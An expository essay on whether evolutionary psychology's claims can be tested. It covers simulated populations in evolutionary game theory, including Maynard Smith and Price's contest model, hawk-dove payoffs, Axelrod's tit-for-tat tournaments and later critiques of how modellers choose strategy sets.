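# Simulated evolving populations as tests of evolutionary psychology

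## What evolutionary psychology claims and how a simulated population works

Evolutionary psychology is the study of the human mind as a set of capacities shaped by natural selection in ancestral conditions. It took its present form in the late 1980s, largely through the work of the psychologist Leda Cosmides and the anthropologist John Tooby. Evolutionary psychologists have since offered explanations of jealousy, disgust, phobias, mate choice, violence and generosity to relatives. These explanations all refer to a process that ran over many thousands of generations and that nobody observed. Since the 1970s other researchers, at first mostly biologists, have studied a comparable process that they can observe, in populations of artificial agents that compete, reproduce and mutate. Both lines of work cover aggression, help to relatives and reciprocity (helping those who help in return), and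 simulations of these behaviors can bear on claims about people.

### The form of a hypothesis

To build a hypothesis of this kind, a researcher identifies a problem that human ancestors faced repeatedly, proposes a mental mechanism that would have solved it, and derives predictions about how people behave now. Cosmides and Tooby cared most about the mechanism, arguing that selection acts on behaviour only indirectly, through whatever in the mind produces it. Laland and Brown (2002), in the chapter *Evolutionary psychology* of *Sense and Nonsense*, illustrate this with jealousy. A man who sees his partner flirting may threaten the rival, sulk, or watch her more closely. Evolutionary psychologists predict the jealousy but do not expect to predict which of these responses will follow. They also accept that the resulting behaviour may not benefit people today, because the mechanism was suited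 to an environment that no longer exists.

The standard example for aggression is Martin Daly and Margo Wilson's work on homicide. The ancestral problem is competition for mates. Some men had several wives and many children while others had none, so men had more to win and lose from rivalry than women did. The proposed mechanism is a male readiness to take risks in competition, even to fight to the death. If men have this mechanism, they should kill other men far more often than women kill other women in every society. In ten years of Canadian records, Daly and Wilson counted 2,861 killings of men by men and 84 of women by women. They found a difference in the same direction in every population covered by 35 studies from around the world.

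The theory of kin altruism starts from Hamilton's rule, which the biologist W. D. Hamilton derived mathematically. Under this rule, helping spreads when *rb* > *c*, where *b* is the benefit to the recipient, *c* is the cost to the helper (both counted in offspring) and *r* is relatedness, or how much more genetically similar the two are than two individuals drawn at random from the population. Relatedness is one half between full siblings and a quarter between uncle and niece. Tooby and Cosmides reasoned that members of a foraging band, many of them relatives, could have gained by helping one another, but only if they could tell who their relatives were and how close. So the mind should contain some way of reading cues to kinship, and people today should help close relatives more readily than distant ones.

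Reciprocity is vulnerable to partners who take favours and never return them. Cosmides proposed a mechanism for noticing such cheats and predicted that people would reason better about a rule when breaking it amounts to cheating. She tested this with a card puzzle devised by Peter Wason. Given the rule "if D on one side, then 3 on the other" and cards showing D, F, 3 and 7, fewer than a quarter of people pick the two cards that could expose a violation (D and 7). When a rule with the same logic is about beer and the legal drinking age, about three quarters get it right. Familiarity does not explain the difference, because people also did well with an invented rule that only tattooed men may eat cassava root. Nettle and Scott-Phillips (2023) point out in *Is a non-evolutionary psychology possible?* that the interpretation is still in dispute, including among researchers who share Cosmides's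 approach.

### Can anyone test such claims?

All three examples use past conditions to explain evidence from living people. Nobody can rerun human evolution with, say, less rivalry among men to see whether the murder figures change. The past conditions are also partly unknown. Much of the field's early writing placed the formative period in the Pleistocene, which ended about 10,000 years ago, and pictured small bands on the African savannah. Laland and Brown object that people of that period also lived in deserts, in forests, by oceans and in the Arctic, and that archaeologists disagree about how far they shared food, hunted large game or kept home bases. Many archaeologists date those habits to only about 40,000 years ago. A hypothesis about exchange within foraging bands therefore depends heavily on which archaeologists are right.

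Another problem is that different histories can lead to the same trait. Gould and Lewontin (1979) made this complaint about evolutionary biology in general in *The Spandrels of San Marco and the Panglossian Paradigm*, which is still the source of most charges of untestability. "Plausible stories can always be told," they wrote. In one of their examples, the biologist David Barash placed a stuffed male bluebird near two nests while the resident male was away, once before the eggs were laid and twice after. The returning male attacked the dummy and his own mate the first time, and much less on the later visits. Barash concluded that selection had made males wary of adultery while they could still lose paternity. Gould and Lewontin suggested instead that the bird had recognised the same dummy, and noted that Barash could have checked by showing a dummy for the first time after laying. Another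 team repeated the work on a related species and found no attacks on mates, but kept the evolutionary explanation and guessed that replacement females were scarcer in that species.

In *Why Evolutionary Psychology (Probably) Isn't Possible*, the philosopher Subrena Smith (2020) makes a more specific version of the charge, which she calls the matching problem. To explain a present mechanism by an ancestral one, a researcher must show that the two are of the same kind, that they have the same function, and that they share that function because the present mechanism descends from the ancestral one. Similar upbringing could produce similar minds in both periods without such inheritance. Biologists who study other traits turn to experiments, related species, fossils or models of optimal design. Smith argues that each of these is unavailable or uninformative for the human mind.

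The fullest recent defence is *Evolutionary Psychology Hypotheses Are Testable and Falsifiable* (2026), by Costello, Sedlacek and colleagues, including David Buss, one of the field's leading figures. They answer the objection that behaviour leaves no fossils by comparing their field to cosmology and geology, where researchers also study a past nobody can revisit and test their ideas by what should be observable now. They then describe three hypotheses from their own field that failed. One was that women prefer more masculine men around ovulation, but a study that followed 584 women and assessed ovulation from hormones found no such shift in their preference for masculine faces. Another was that men turn to rape when they lack other chances to reproduce, but in several studies the men with more consensual partners reported using more coercion.

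The remaining case is kin altruism. E. O. Wilson had suggested that genes associated with male homosexuality could persist if gay men gave enough help to their relatives. Some studies in Samoa and Mexico found that males attracted to men invested more in nieces and nephews. Studies in Canada, Japan, Spain, the United States and Britain did not, and one found that gay men gave less money to siblings than other men did. Under Hamilton's rule, a man who forgoes two children (*c* = 2) to help a full sibling (*r* = ½) must add four nieces or nephews to offset the loss. Costello and colleagues know of no evidence of an effect near that size.

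I think anyone who reads the cases has to accept the narrow defence that components of evolutionary psychology are falsifiable. Even Moore (2025), a critic, grants this in *Components of Evolutionary Psychology are Falsifiable*, as Costello and colleagues noted with satisfaction in their reply, *Beyond falsifiability* (2026).

Moore also complains that evolutionary psychologists protect their central assumption, that selection shaped many human behavioural mechanisms, by revising lower-level hypotheses whenever a prediction fails. Costello and colleagues describe the same practice and regard it as normal science.

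The exchange does not solve Smith's problem. An evolutionary hypothesis is false if the mechanism it predicts does not exist, but finding the mechanism does not show that selection produced it, because culture or general learning may have done so instead. Costello and colleagues acknowledge this and rely on agreement among many kinds of evidence. They also concede that the field depends too much on verbal argument, and they call for mathematical and computational models that require researchers to state their assumptions. In *Not Just a Theory*, Servedio, Brandvain and colleagues (2014) argue for such models in evolutionary biology generally, because researchers can use them to check whether the conclusion of a verbal hypothesis follows from its premises, and often discover hidden premises in the process.

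### The prisoner's dilemma

Many of these models use the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better if they both cooperate than if they both defect. The numbers below are conventional payoffs to the row player, meaning what that player gains from the encounter. Modellers usually convert these payoffs into numbers of offspring.

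| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| Player cooperates | 3 | 0 |
| Player defects | 5 | 1 |

Against a cooperator, defecting earns 5 instead of 3. Against a defector it earns 1 instead of 0. Yet two defectors get 1 each where two cooperators would have had 3. (For repeated games modellers usually add the condition that steady cooperation must beat taking turns at exploitation, as it does here: two rounds of 3 make 6, while a 5 and a 0 make 5.)

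When members of a large population are paired at random and play the game once, a cooperator earns 3*x* on average and a defector earns 5*x* + (1 − *x*), or 4*x* + 1, where *x* is the share of the population that cooperates. The defector always earns more, by *x* + 1. With half the population cooperating, the averages are 1.5 and 3. Defectors therefore leave more offspring in every generation, and cooperation dies out. Any model in which cooperation spreads must add something to this one, such as repeated meetings between the same partners or interaction among relatives.

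That result can be worked out with algebra, but Adami, Schossau and Hintze (2014) explain in *Evolutionary Game Theory using Agent-based Methods* when algebra is not enough. The usual equations assume an infinite, perfectly mixed population and a fixed list of strategies, and the outcome can change when those assumptions don't hold. In one version of rock-paper-scissors, the equations give an endless cycle in which each strategy in turn nearly takes over. When Adami and colleagues simulated 1,024 individuals playing the same game without mutation, one strategy permanently eliminated the others, and chance determined which. Mutation is a worse difficulty because it keeps introducing strategies that were not on the list.

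### One generation, step by step

An agent-based model is a computer simulation in which many agents follow rules and interact, and the researcher records the results for the whole population. In *Evolutionary instability of Zero Determinant strategies demonstrates that winning isn't everything*, Adami and Hintze (2012) used a compact agent-based model for the repeated prisoner's dilemma.

Each agent inherits five genes, and each gene is a probability of cooperating. One applies to the first move with a new partner. The other four apply after the four possible outcomes of the previous move: both cooperated, both defected, the agent exploited its partner, or the partner exploited the agent. An agent with five zeros always defects. Each agent plays eight others picked at random, and the program adds up its payoffs. The program then removes 1% of the population and replaces them with copies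 of survivors, which it picks with a probability proportional to their fitness. Finally, each gene has a 1% chance of mutating to a new value anywhere between 0 and 1.

The cycle then repeats. Because only 1% of agents die in each round, about a hundred rounds correspond to one generation, whereas other modellers replace the whole population at once. At the end, Adami and Hintze traced the fittest agent's ancestors back to the start to find the sequence of mutations that had led to the winning strategy. They averaged over many runs because any single run is noisy. Human evolution happened only once, and researchers have no comparable record of its mutations.

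### Six decisions the modeller makes

The cycle has no rule requiring agents to cooperate or fight, but the modeller fixes six things before the first generation, and each can determine what evolves.

| Decision | What it settles | In Adami and Hintze's model |
|---|---|---|
| Strategy set | All the behaviours agents can have or acquire by mutation | Cooperating or defecting, with memory of one move |
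| Payoffs | What an agent gains or loses in an interaction | A repeated prisoner's dilemma |
| Genotype-to-behaviour map | How inherited code produces behaviour | Five genes, each a probability |
| Population structure | Who meets, competes with and reproduces near whom | Eight partners drawn at random |
| Reproduction rule | How payoffs become offspring, and who dies | 1% replaced per round, parents chosen by fitness |
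| Mutation | How often offspring differ from parents, and by how much | 1% per gene, any new value |

The strategy set limits what the simulation can show. These agents cannot recognise a brother, run away or warn a neighbour, so the simulation cannot test whether such abilities would have evolved. The way genes map to behaviour also affects the results, though this is easier to overlook. Here a lineage of constant defectors needs changes in three genes to become constant cooperators: the ones for the first move, the move after mutual cooperation and the move after being exploited. The other two genes don't need to change because they apply only when the agent has itself just defected. If the modeller had used a single gene with two settings, one mutation would be enough, and a population could switch back and forth far more easily.

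Population structure matters most for kin altruism, where changing only how agents are placed may change whether altruism evolves. When partners are drawn at random from the whole population, their average relatedness is zero, so by Hamilton's rule costly help cannot evolve, however large the benefit. If offspring settle beside their parents, neighbours become relatives. Help can then spread even among agents that cannot recognise kin, though competition between neighbours can cancel the advantage.

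Mutation rates are usually much higher in simulations than in nature. Adami and colleagues put the usual simulated rate at about one mutation per genome per generation, chosen for speed, compared with roughly 5 per 10,000 genomes in the bacterium *E. coli*. They calculate that a thousand agents at the high rate produce about as many beneficial mutations per generation as ten million bacteria at the low rate, around a hundred in both cases. This gives some reassurance about comparisons with bacteria, but it is less clear what it implies for a small population of primates.

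### Possibility claims and history claims

Suppose a modeller builds a population in which the winners of fights father most of the young, and lethal aggression evolves. This result supports the possibility claim that selection could produce the trait under the stated conditions. Daly and Wilson's explanation of homicide makes the history claim that selection did produce the trait in this way in a real lineage. Philosophers of biology similarly distinguish "how-possibly" from "how-actually" explanations, though Bokulich (2014), in *How the Tiger Bush Got Its Stripes*, notes that there is little agreement about where to draw the line.

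Showing that a trait could have evolved in a certain way is far from showing that it did. Pearson (2018), in *How-Possibly Explanation in Biology*, sets out five kinds of evidence that the philosopher Robert Brandon required for a complete explanation of an adaptation: that selection acted on the trait, what in the environment caused that selection, that the trait is heritable, how the population was structured, and which form of the trait came first. In a simulation, the modeller has all five, having programmed some and recorded the rest. For male violence in human ancestors, researchers must look for all five in bones, genes, living foragers and other apes. A second modeller might also get lethal aggression from a different cause, such as defence of food, which would leave two possible histories instead of one.

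Showing that a trait could evolve is still useful, because people often doubt that selection could produce a particular trait, such as costly help to others, and one working example removes that doubt. Failure can also be informative. If the trait does not evolve under the conditions that a hypothesis specifies, its defenders must find a fault in the model or amend the hypothesis, which is close to the explicit test that Gould and Lewontin wanted. The failure carries more weight if it is robust, meaning that it persists when modelers change the six decisions.

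Researchers can also test a simulation's result against data on living people. In *How Are Mate Preferences Linked with Actual Mate Selection?* (2016), Conroy-Beam and Buss simulated a population in which seven rules for combining preferences into a choice of mate competed. They then checked whether the most successful rules predicted who was paired with whom in three samples of real couples. A good match would support a claim about how people choose mates now, but it would not show whether human ancestors acquired the rule the way the agents did.

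## Contests and repeated games between strategies written by the modeller

The quickest way to make a simulated population is to write a few behaviours by hand and let them compete. Biologists first did this to explain why animals hold back in fights, and the political scientist Robert Axelrod later did the same to explain reciprocity. They used few strategies, so a reader can see exactly what the modeller put in and try changing it.

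### Why fighting animals hold back

Males of many snake species wrestle without biting. Mule deer bucks crash their antlers together furiously but do not strike an opponent that turns away and exposes its flank. The winner gains mates or territory, so one might expect selection to favour a male that bites. The accepted explanation was that restraint helps the species survive, but Maynard Smith and Price (1973), in *The Logic of Animal Conflict*, thought that selection between groups was effective only in special circumstances. They used a computer to check whether selection between individuals could produce restraint even in theory.

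They described a fight as a series of alternating moves. On each move an animal can use a conventional tactic such as wrestling, use a dangerous one such as biting, or retreat and lose. A dangerous move has a 10% chance of seriously injuring the opponent, which must then retreat. Winning is worth 60 points, a serious injury costs 100 and a scratch costs 2. An uninjured animal also gets up to 20 points for a short fight, which saves time and energy. Maynard Smith and Price wrote five strategies:

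- Mouse never uses dangerous tactics and retreats at once from an opponent that does.
- Hawk always uses dangerous tactics, until it is injured or the opponent retreats.
- Bully attacks first, goes back to conventional tactics if the opponent fights back, and retreats from a second attack.
- Retaliator fights conventionally unless attacked, and then answers in kind.
- Prober-Retaliator behaves like Retaliator but tries a dangerous move 5% of the time, and keeps attacking if the opponent does not respond.

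The program ran 2,000 fights for each of the fifteen possible pairings. Each row below shows the five strategies' average payoffs against one kind of opponent.

| Opponent | Mouse earns | Hawk earns | Bully earns | Retaliator earns | Prober-Retaliator earns |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mouse | 29.0 | 80.0 | 80.0 | 29.0 | 56.7 |
| Hawk | 19.5 | −19.5 | 4.9 | −22.3 | −20.1 |
| Bully | 19.5 | 74.6 | 41.5 | 57.1 | 59.4 |
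| Retaliator | 29.0 | −18.1 | 11.9 | 29.0 | 26.9 |
| Prober-Retaliator | 17.2 | −18.9 | 11.2 | 23.1 | 21.9 |

The computer simulated only the fights, and Maynard Smith and Price inferred how the population would evolve by comparing the payoffs within each row. To do this they introduced the evolutionarily stable strategy, which no rare alternative can displace once nearly everyone uses it. In a population made up almost entirely of Hawks, nearly every opponent is a Hawk, so only the Hawk row matters. In that row Hawk averages −19.5, Mouse 19.5 and Bully 4.9. Mouse and Bully would both spread, so Hawk is not stable. In the Retaliator row, no strategy scores higher than Retaliator's own 29.0. Maynard Smith and Price concluded that the population would end up mainly as Retaliators or Prober-Retaliators, and that selection between individuals was enough to explain limited fighting.

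The case for Retaliator as a stable strategy is weaker than the case against Hawk. Mouse earns 29.0 against Retaliator, the same as Retaliator earns against itself, because neither attacks in these contests. When there is such a tie, the stricter definition that Maynard Smith and Price give later in the paper requires Retaliator to do better against Mouse than Mouse does against itself. Both get 29.0, so Mice can accumulate by chance. Once they pass 7% of the population, probing becomes advantageous and Prober-Retaliator replaces Retaliator.

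Gale and Eaves found a bigger problem when they re-examined the model in 1975. *The Logic of Asymmetric Contests* (Maynard Smith and Parker, 1976) reports their finding that the same five strategies have a second stable outcome, a mixture of Hawks and Bullies. The 1973 payoff table confirms this. In a population of about 58% Hawks and 42% Bullies, both average 20.4 points. A Mouse would get 19.5, a Prober-Retaliator 13.6 and a Retaliator 11.4, so none of these three can spread. Animals with the same weapons and payoffs can therefore evolve either restraint or habitual attack, depending on how their ancestors behaved. Maynard Smith and Parker were untroubled by this and compared it to ostriches, antelopes and kangaroos, which have all evolved to run fast on open plains in different ways. They also warned that a modeller can show that a strategy is stable only against a specified set of alternatives,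 a limit that applies to every model of this kind.

The modellers drew the alternative strategies from their own reading. Leimar and McNamara (2023), in *Game theory in biology*, trace Retaliator to Cold War theories of deterrence, which Price knew well. The simulation compared this strategy, which Price already had in mind, with four others.

### What the prize and the injury decide

The hawk-dove game, which later writers often credit to the 1973 paper, is simpler than the game in that paper. Two agents contest a prize. A hawk fights until it is injured or its opponent retreats. A dove only displays, and retreats if attacked. Suppose the prize is worth 50 points and an injury takes away 100. Two hawks each have an even chance of gaining 50 or losing 100, so they average (50 − 100)/2 = −25. Two doves each have an even chance of the prize, so they average 25.

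| | Against a hawk | Against a dove |
|---|---|---|
| Hawk | −25 | 50 |
| Dove | 0 | 25 |

Let *p* be the share of hawks in a large population that meets at random. A hawk then averages −25*p* + 50(1 − *p*), or 50 − 75*p*, and a dove averages 25(1 − *p*), or 25 − 25*p*. The two averages are equal when *p* is one half, and the population tends to return to this mix. If hawks rise to 60%, they average 5 while doves average 10, so the share of hawks falls. If hawks drop to 40%, they average 20 while doves average 15, so their share rises. The population could be half hawks and half doves, or it could be made up of identical agents that each escalate half the time. The average payoffs are the same in both cases, but a psychologist would want to know which one held, because the first population has two kinds of mind and the second has only one.

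When the prize is smaller than the injury cost, the stable share of hawks is the prize divided by that cost. With an injury cost of 100, a prize of 90 gives 90% hawks. If the prize rises to 120, two hawks average 10 each, a hawk meeting a dove gets 120 and the dove gets 0, and two doves average 60 each. A hawk now does better than a dove against either opponent, so everyone becomes a hawk. They average 10 each, whereas a population of doves would average 60, so the contest is a one-shot prisoner's dilemma in which fighting corresponds to defection.

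Whether restraint evolves therefore depends on a ratio that the modeller supplies. The same is true of the 1973 model. Maynard Smith and Price noted that Hawk becomes stable if the chance of injury from a dangerous move rises from 10% to 90%, since whoever strikes first then usually wins. Hawk also becomes the best strategy if retreating carries the same penalty as a serious injury, as it would for an animal that gets only one fight in its life.

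One response is to let the injury cost evolve too. In *Evolutionarily stable payoff matrix in hawk–dove games*, Király, Varga and colleagues (2024) gave agents an inherited fighting ability that affects both the chance of winning and the cost of losing. As long as behaviour evolved much faster than fighting ability, the share of hawks multiplied by the injury cost always equalled the prize, whereas they had expected selection to minimise the cost of fights. Fights therefore become rarer as they become more dangerous. With a prize of 50, for example, doubling the injury cost from 100 to 200 would cut the share of hawks from a half to a quarter. But the modeller still chooses the prize and the formula that relates ability to injury.

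Adding one more behaviour can also overturn the half-and-half result. *Evolutionary games under incompetence* (2017) describes a version in which the mix of hawks and doves survives a few retaliators, but a large enough group of retaliators, together with doves, drives the hawks out. Maynard Smith and Parker let agents notice which of them had reached the prize first. If everyone follows the rule "fight if you were first, retreat if you were second", nobody gets hurt and each agent averages 25, twice what it would earn in the half-and-half mix. This rule displaces the mix. The opposite rule, under which owners give way to intruders, is just as stable.

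Biologists can at least compare species in which the prize differs. Leimar and McNamara point to newly emerged honeybee queens, which fight to the death because at most one can inherit the colony. Among fig wasps, males injure one another more severely in species where fewer females emerge from each fig. Leimar and McNamara conclude that the prospect of future reproduction explains when animals fight dangerously, and that the threat of retaliation, which was central to the 1973 paper, is not crucial. In *The early rise and spread of evolutionary game theory*, Grodwohl and Parker (2023) use Maynard Smith's and Price's papers to show that both men had doubts about how far the models applied to real animals.

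Daly and Wilson's account of homicide has the same structure as the hawk-dove game, with a large prize and a man who may have little left to lose if he backs down. In the game, lethal risk-taking would follow if the ratio of the prize's value to the harm from injury were high enough. Nobody has measured that ratio for ancestral men, and the game cannot supply it.

### Tit-for-tat and the company it kept

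Defection is always the better move when strangers play the prisoner's dilemma once. The biologist Robert Trivers argued in 1971 that repeated dealings change this, because a partner can withhold help from a cheat. Most of what he wrote about this kind of reciprocity concerned people. In 1979 Axelrod set out to learn how to play the repeated game well. He invited researchers who had written on the game to submit programs, and received 14. Each played 200 moves against every other program, against a copy of itself and against a program that moved at random. The payoffs for each move were the conventional 5, 3, 1 and 0 points. Mutual cooperation earned each player 3, so two programs that always cooperated would score 600 each.

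The winner was tit-for-tat, which Anatol Rapoport had submitted. It cooperates first and then copies its opponent's last move. It averaged 504 points per match, compared with 500 and 486 for the next two programs. It never outscored an opponent in a match, because it never defects more often than its opponent does. Axelrod published an analysis and held a second tournament with 63 programs and an undisclosed number of moves. Tit-for-tat won again. He thought it succeeded because it was "nice" (never the first to defect), quick to retaliate, forgiving and easy to understand.

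In 1981 Axelrod worked with Hamilton, who formulated Hamilton's rule, to apply the result to biology. The main requirement is that partners are likely to meet again. If there is a 90% chance of another round after each one, a game lasts ten rounds on average. Two tit-for-tat players each earn 3 a round, or 30 on average. A constant defector playing tit-for-tat earns 5 in the first round and 1 in each of the other nine, or 14. So defectors cannot invade a population of tit-for-tat players, but they could if the chance of another round were below one half.

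Defection is also stable. Two constant defectors earn 10 each, while a lone tit-for-tat player among them loses the first round and ends with 9. To get started, tit-for-tat players need to meet one another more often than they would by chance. With these numbers, one meeting in twenty is just enough, since their average score is then 0.05 × 30 + 0.95 × 9 = 10.05. Axelrod and Hamilton suggested that clusters of relatives could have provided those first partners, so on their account reciprocity may have needed kin altruism to begin.

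The argument became one of the most cited in the study of cooperation. Leimar and McNamara think it was influential more for what it suggested than for what it demonstrated. Other researchers soon pointed out that tit-for-tat is not evolutionarily stable, because an agent that always cooperates does just as well among tit-for-tat players, much as Mouse does among Retaliators.

The tournament victories also depended heavily on who else had entered. The top eight programs in the first tournament were all nice, and nice programs score 600 or close to it against each other. Axelrod observed that two lower-ranked entries, by Downing and Graaskamp, largely decided the order among these eight, and he called the two entries "kingmakers". Tit-for-tat scored 597 against each. None of the other seven nice programs scored more than 433 against Graaskamp's entry, and only the runner-up scored more than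 309 against Downing's.

Amnon Rapoport (not Anatol), Seale and Colman (2015), in *Is Tit-for-Tat the Answer?*, used the surviving score table to test other tournament rules. They divided the 15 programs into three groups of five in all 756,756 possible ways, with the group winners meeting in a final each time. Tit-for-tat won 11% of these tournaments, the original runner-up won 30%, and the program that had come sixth won 25%. When only the eight nice programs played, tit-for-tat tied with three others for last place.

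In *Reviving, reproducing, and revisiting Axelrod's second tournament*, Knight, Campbell and colleagues (2025) got the code submitted to the second tournament, written in Fortran in the 1970s, to run again. They repeated the tournament 25,000 times because several programs make random choices. Tit-for-tat won 63% of the runs. A more elaborate relative by Otto Borufsen, which reviews its opponent's record every 25 moves, won 31% and could easily have become the famous strategy instead. When Knight and colleagues added newer strategies, they found that the original field had been especially favourable to tit-for-tat, which was hard to beat as long as the original entries made up most of the competition. Tit-for-tat never won in the 176-strategy tournament that Harper and colleagues (2017) ran 50,000 times in *Reinforcement learning produces dominant strategies for the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*.

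Axelrod's general advice has survived better than his champion. In the revived tournament, successful programs still tended to cooperate, respond to defection and forgive.

### Leaving fewer strategies out

García and Traulsen (2025), in *Picking strategies in games of cooperation*, criticise evolutionary models in general for this weakness. Modellers usually pick the strategies by hand, and the choice can decide whether cooperation evolves. Their first example has three strategies in a repeated prisoner's dilemma: always cooperate, always defect and tit-for-tat.

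In an infinite population, where each strategy grows or shrinks according to how its payoff compares with the average, this model can settle either on constant defection or on cooperation with tit-for-tat present, depending on the starting mix. García and Traulsen then simulated a population of 20 agents that tend to copy successful others and, about one time in a thousand, adopt a strategy at random. This population does not settle permanently. It spends much of its time as a mixture of tit-for-tat players and unconditional cooperators, who all cooperate and earn the same, so their proportions drift. When unconditional cooperators become common, defectors exploit them and take over. The long-run amount of cooperation then depends on how easily tit-for-tat can return.

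García and Traulsen object that two of the three strategies are cooperative, which in itself favours cooperation when selection is weak and chance matters more. The model also leaves out five of the eight possible strategies for an agent that can remember its partner's last move. Each strategy consists of an opening move, a response to cooperation and a response to defection, with two options for each.

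| Opening move | If partner cooperated | If partner defected | In the three-strategy model? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | Cooperate | Cooperate | Yes (always cooperate) |
| Cooperate | Cooperate | Defect | Yes (tit-for-tat) |
| Cooperate | Defect | Cooperate | No |
| Cooperate | Defect | Defect | No |
| Defect | Cooperate | Cooperate | No |
| Defect | Cooperate | Defect | No |
| Defect | Defect | Cooperate | No |
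| Defect | Defect | Defect | Yes (always defect) |

When García and Traulsen included every strategy of this kind instead of only three, cooperation based on reciprocity still evolved, but there was less of it. They call the difference modest but noticeable. One strategy that a modeller would normally discard, cooperating once and then always defecting, could become as common as constant defection. García and Traulsen accept the three-strategy model as long as someone checks it against a fuller set.

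Their second example concerns punishment, which Axelrod also later simulated in a model of norms. Five agents can each pay 1 into a common pool. The pool triples and is split equally among all five, so a contributor gets back only 0.6 of each unit it pays in. Everyone gains 2 if all contribute, but each does better by keeping its money. Agents may then pay to fine those who gave nothing. If everyone has to play, defectors prevail. In an influential model, Hauert and colleagues added a "loner", who stays out of the game for a guaranteed payoff of 1. This is better than the zero that a group of defectors gets, so loners can replace defectors, and cooperators and punishers can then replace loners. The population cycles, but spends most of its time with punishers in the majority and cooperation high.

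That model has four strategies: cooperator, punisher, defector and loner. Only cooperators can punish, and they can punish only defectors. Yet in experiments, some people who contribute nothing pay to punish those who do contribute, which researchers call antisocial punishment. If an agent can contribute, defect or stay out, and can separately punish or spare each of those three types, there are 3 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 24 strategies. Rand and Nowak studied all 24 together and found that cooperation collapsed.

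Cooperation can survive antisocial punishment if loners can neither punish nor be punished. This intermediate set of strategies has eight kinds of participant and one kind of loner. Defectors can still punish cooperators, yet when selection is strong the result is the same as with the original four strategies. Cooperation collapses only if participants can punish loners, which prevents the population from escaping defection. García and Traulsen suggest considering what the game represents. In a group hunt, someone who stayed at home cannot see who did their share and so cannot sensibly punish anyone. Whether the hunters could punish the person who stayed at home depends on the society, and the modeller has to decide.

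In their last example, which is about reputation, agents decide whether to help others based on whether the recipients are in good standing, and a social norm determines how each act changes the actor's standing. If the modeller imposes one suitable norm on everybody, cooperation is high. If agents can also inherit any of 16 norms, giving 64 strategies, cooperation collapses. Agents who behave alike but judge differently get the same payoffs, so norms drift until they no longer protect cooperation. Experiments have found that people vary in the norms they apply, which makes a single imposed norm hard to defend as a description of human beings.

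García and Traulsen draw a principle from each example. A strategy set should contain all strategies that need the same computing ability, without favouring one side. The modeller should spell out the interaction, including who can observe and affect whom. The assumptions should fit broad, known facts about behaviour. One objection is that including all these strategies fills models with behaviours nobody observes. García and Traulsen answer that a rare strategy can still let a population move into or out of cooperation, and that a model of punishment is more convincing if it also explains why antisocial punishment is absent.

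This is good advice, but the modeller must still decide what agents can remember. The eight strategies are a complete set only for agents that remember their partner's last move but not their own. An agent that remembers both can play "win-stay, lose-shift", which is not among the eight. This strategy repeats its last move after a good payoff and changes it after a bad one, and it outcompetes tit-for-tat when players sometimes make mistakes.

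### Larger sets and too many stable outcomes

The number of possible strategies soon becomes unmanageable as memories get longer, so some researchers have collected strategies instead of enumerating them. In *Evolution reinforces cooperation with the emergence of self-recognition mechanisms*, Knight, Harper and colleagues (2018) took 164 strategies from an open-source library, ranging from tit-for-tat to neural networks. They put every pair of strategies into populations of 2 to 14 agents and repeated each contest 1,000 times. At each step, an agent reproduced with a probability proportional to its payoff, and its copy replaced a random agent. This continued without mutation until only one strategy was left. A strategy was a good invader if a single copy of it often took over the population, and a good resistor if it often kept a single newcomer out.

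The best invaders were strategies that an evolutionary algorithm had trained to score as highly as possible. They were generally nice and retaliated against defection, much as Axelrod would have predicted. The best resistors were less friendly. They began with a fixed sequence of moves, or handshake, and cooperated only with opponents that made the same moves. One of them opened with two cooperations and a defection. No one had programmed this handshake, which emerged when the researchers trained the strategy to take over populations. It allowed the strategy to recognise copies of itself, which Knight and colleagues compare to kin recognition in animals. A tournament that counted only total points would have undervalued this ability, and someone writing a short list of strategies by hand would probably not have thought of it. However, the 164 strategies were ones that programmers happened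 to contribute, not an unbiased sample, and the populations contained only two strategies at a time.

Another way to avoid a list is to let responses vary continuously. In *Critical Dynamics in the Evolution of Stochastic Strategies*, Iliopoulos, Hintze and Adami (2010) used genes that set five probabilities of cooperating. Adami and Hintze later used the same scheme in the model described earlier. None of the 32 strategies with fixed responses appeared in the traced lineages. Whether cooperation evolved depended on the mutation rate, which the researchers still had to choose. On a grid where agents played their neighbours and 1% died in each round, a mutation rate of 0.5% per gene led to cooperation and a rate of 5% led to defection, with the switch near 2.5%. When neighbours' strategies change quickly, their past moves don't reliably predict their next ones, so reciprocity stops being an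 advantage.

Enlarging the set of strategies also makes it harder to predict what evolution should produce, because in repeated games a very wide range of behaviour can be stable if partners respond to it suitably. Game theorists call this result the folk theorem. For example, two agents could keep cooperating only on every third round if each punished any departure from the pattern.

In *Evolutionary parsimony*, André proposes narrowing the range of outcomes to those evolution could reach. The modeller starts from an ancestral strategy and lists every mutant that would do strictly better than the current population. The modeller assumes that the most probable of these mutations, usually the smallest change, always happens first and spreads through the whole population, then repeats the process from the new strategy until no mutant does better. A mutant that cooperates on every third round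 must be able to count rounds as well as respond to its partner. A simpler mutant that only responds to its partner would do at least as well against the ancestors and would arrive first, so such arbitrary patterns never get started.

André also applies the rule to hawk-dove. Agents that begin by ignoring who arrived first will not evolve an ownership rule without some difference between the two sides. But if one side loses even slightly less by fighting, selection can enlarge that difference until one side always takes the prize. In the ultimatum game, where one player proposes how to divide a sum and the other accepts or refuses, the rule predicts that responders will accept any offer, however small. People often refuse low offers in experiments, and part of the dispute over one-shot generosity is whether they do so because they evolved to deal with partners they would meet again. For reciprocity,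 André's rule allows two outcomes, full cooperation and none, and doesn't predict which will occur.

Knight, Harper and colleagues' strategies could evolve handshakes, fixed opening sequences of exactly the arbitrary kind that André rules out, because they were trained in populations where half the agents were already copies of the strategy in training. Each strategy therefore always had partners that shared its handshake, whereas a single mutant with a new handshake would have none. André's result relies on ignoring mutants that do exactly as well as the current population, the kind that undermine tit-for-tat in García and Traulsen's simulations, though he reports nearly identical results without that assumption. His ranking of mutations also assumes that strategies are encoded as small machines that move between states, and a brain might make quite different changes easy. He acknowledges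 that the most likely mutation does not always come first and presents the rule as an approximation.

### What a short strategy set can establish

Maynard Smith and Price wanted to know whether selection between individuals could favour restraint at all. Five strategies were enough to show that it could, just as tit-for-tat was enough to show that selfish agents could sustain cooperation. Both are claims about what is possible, and the later criticism does not refute them.

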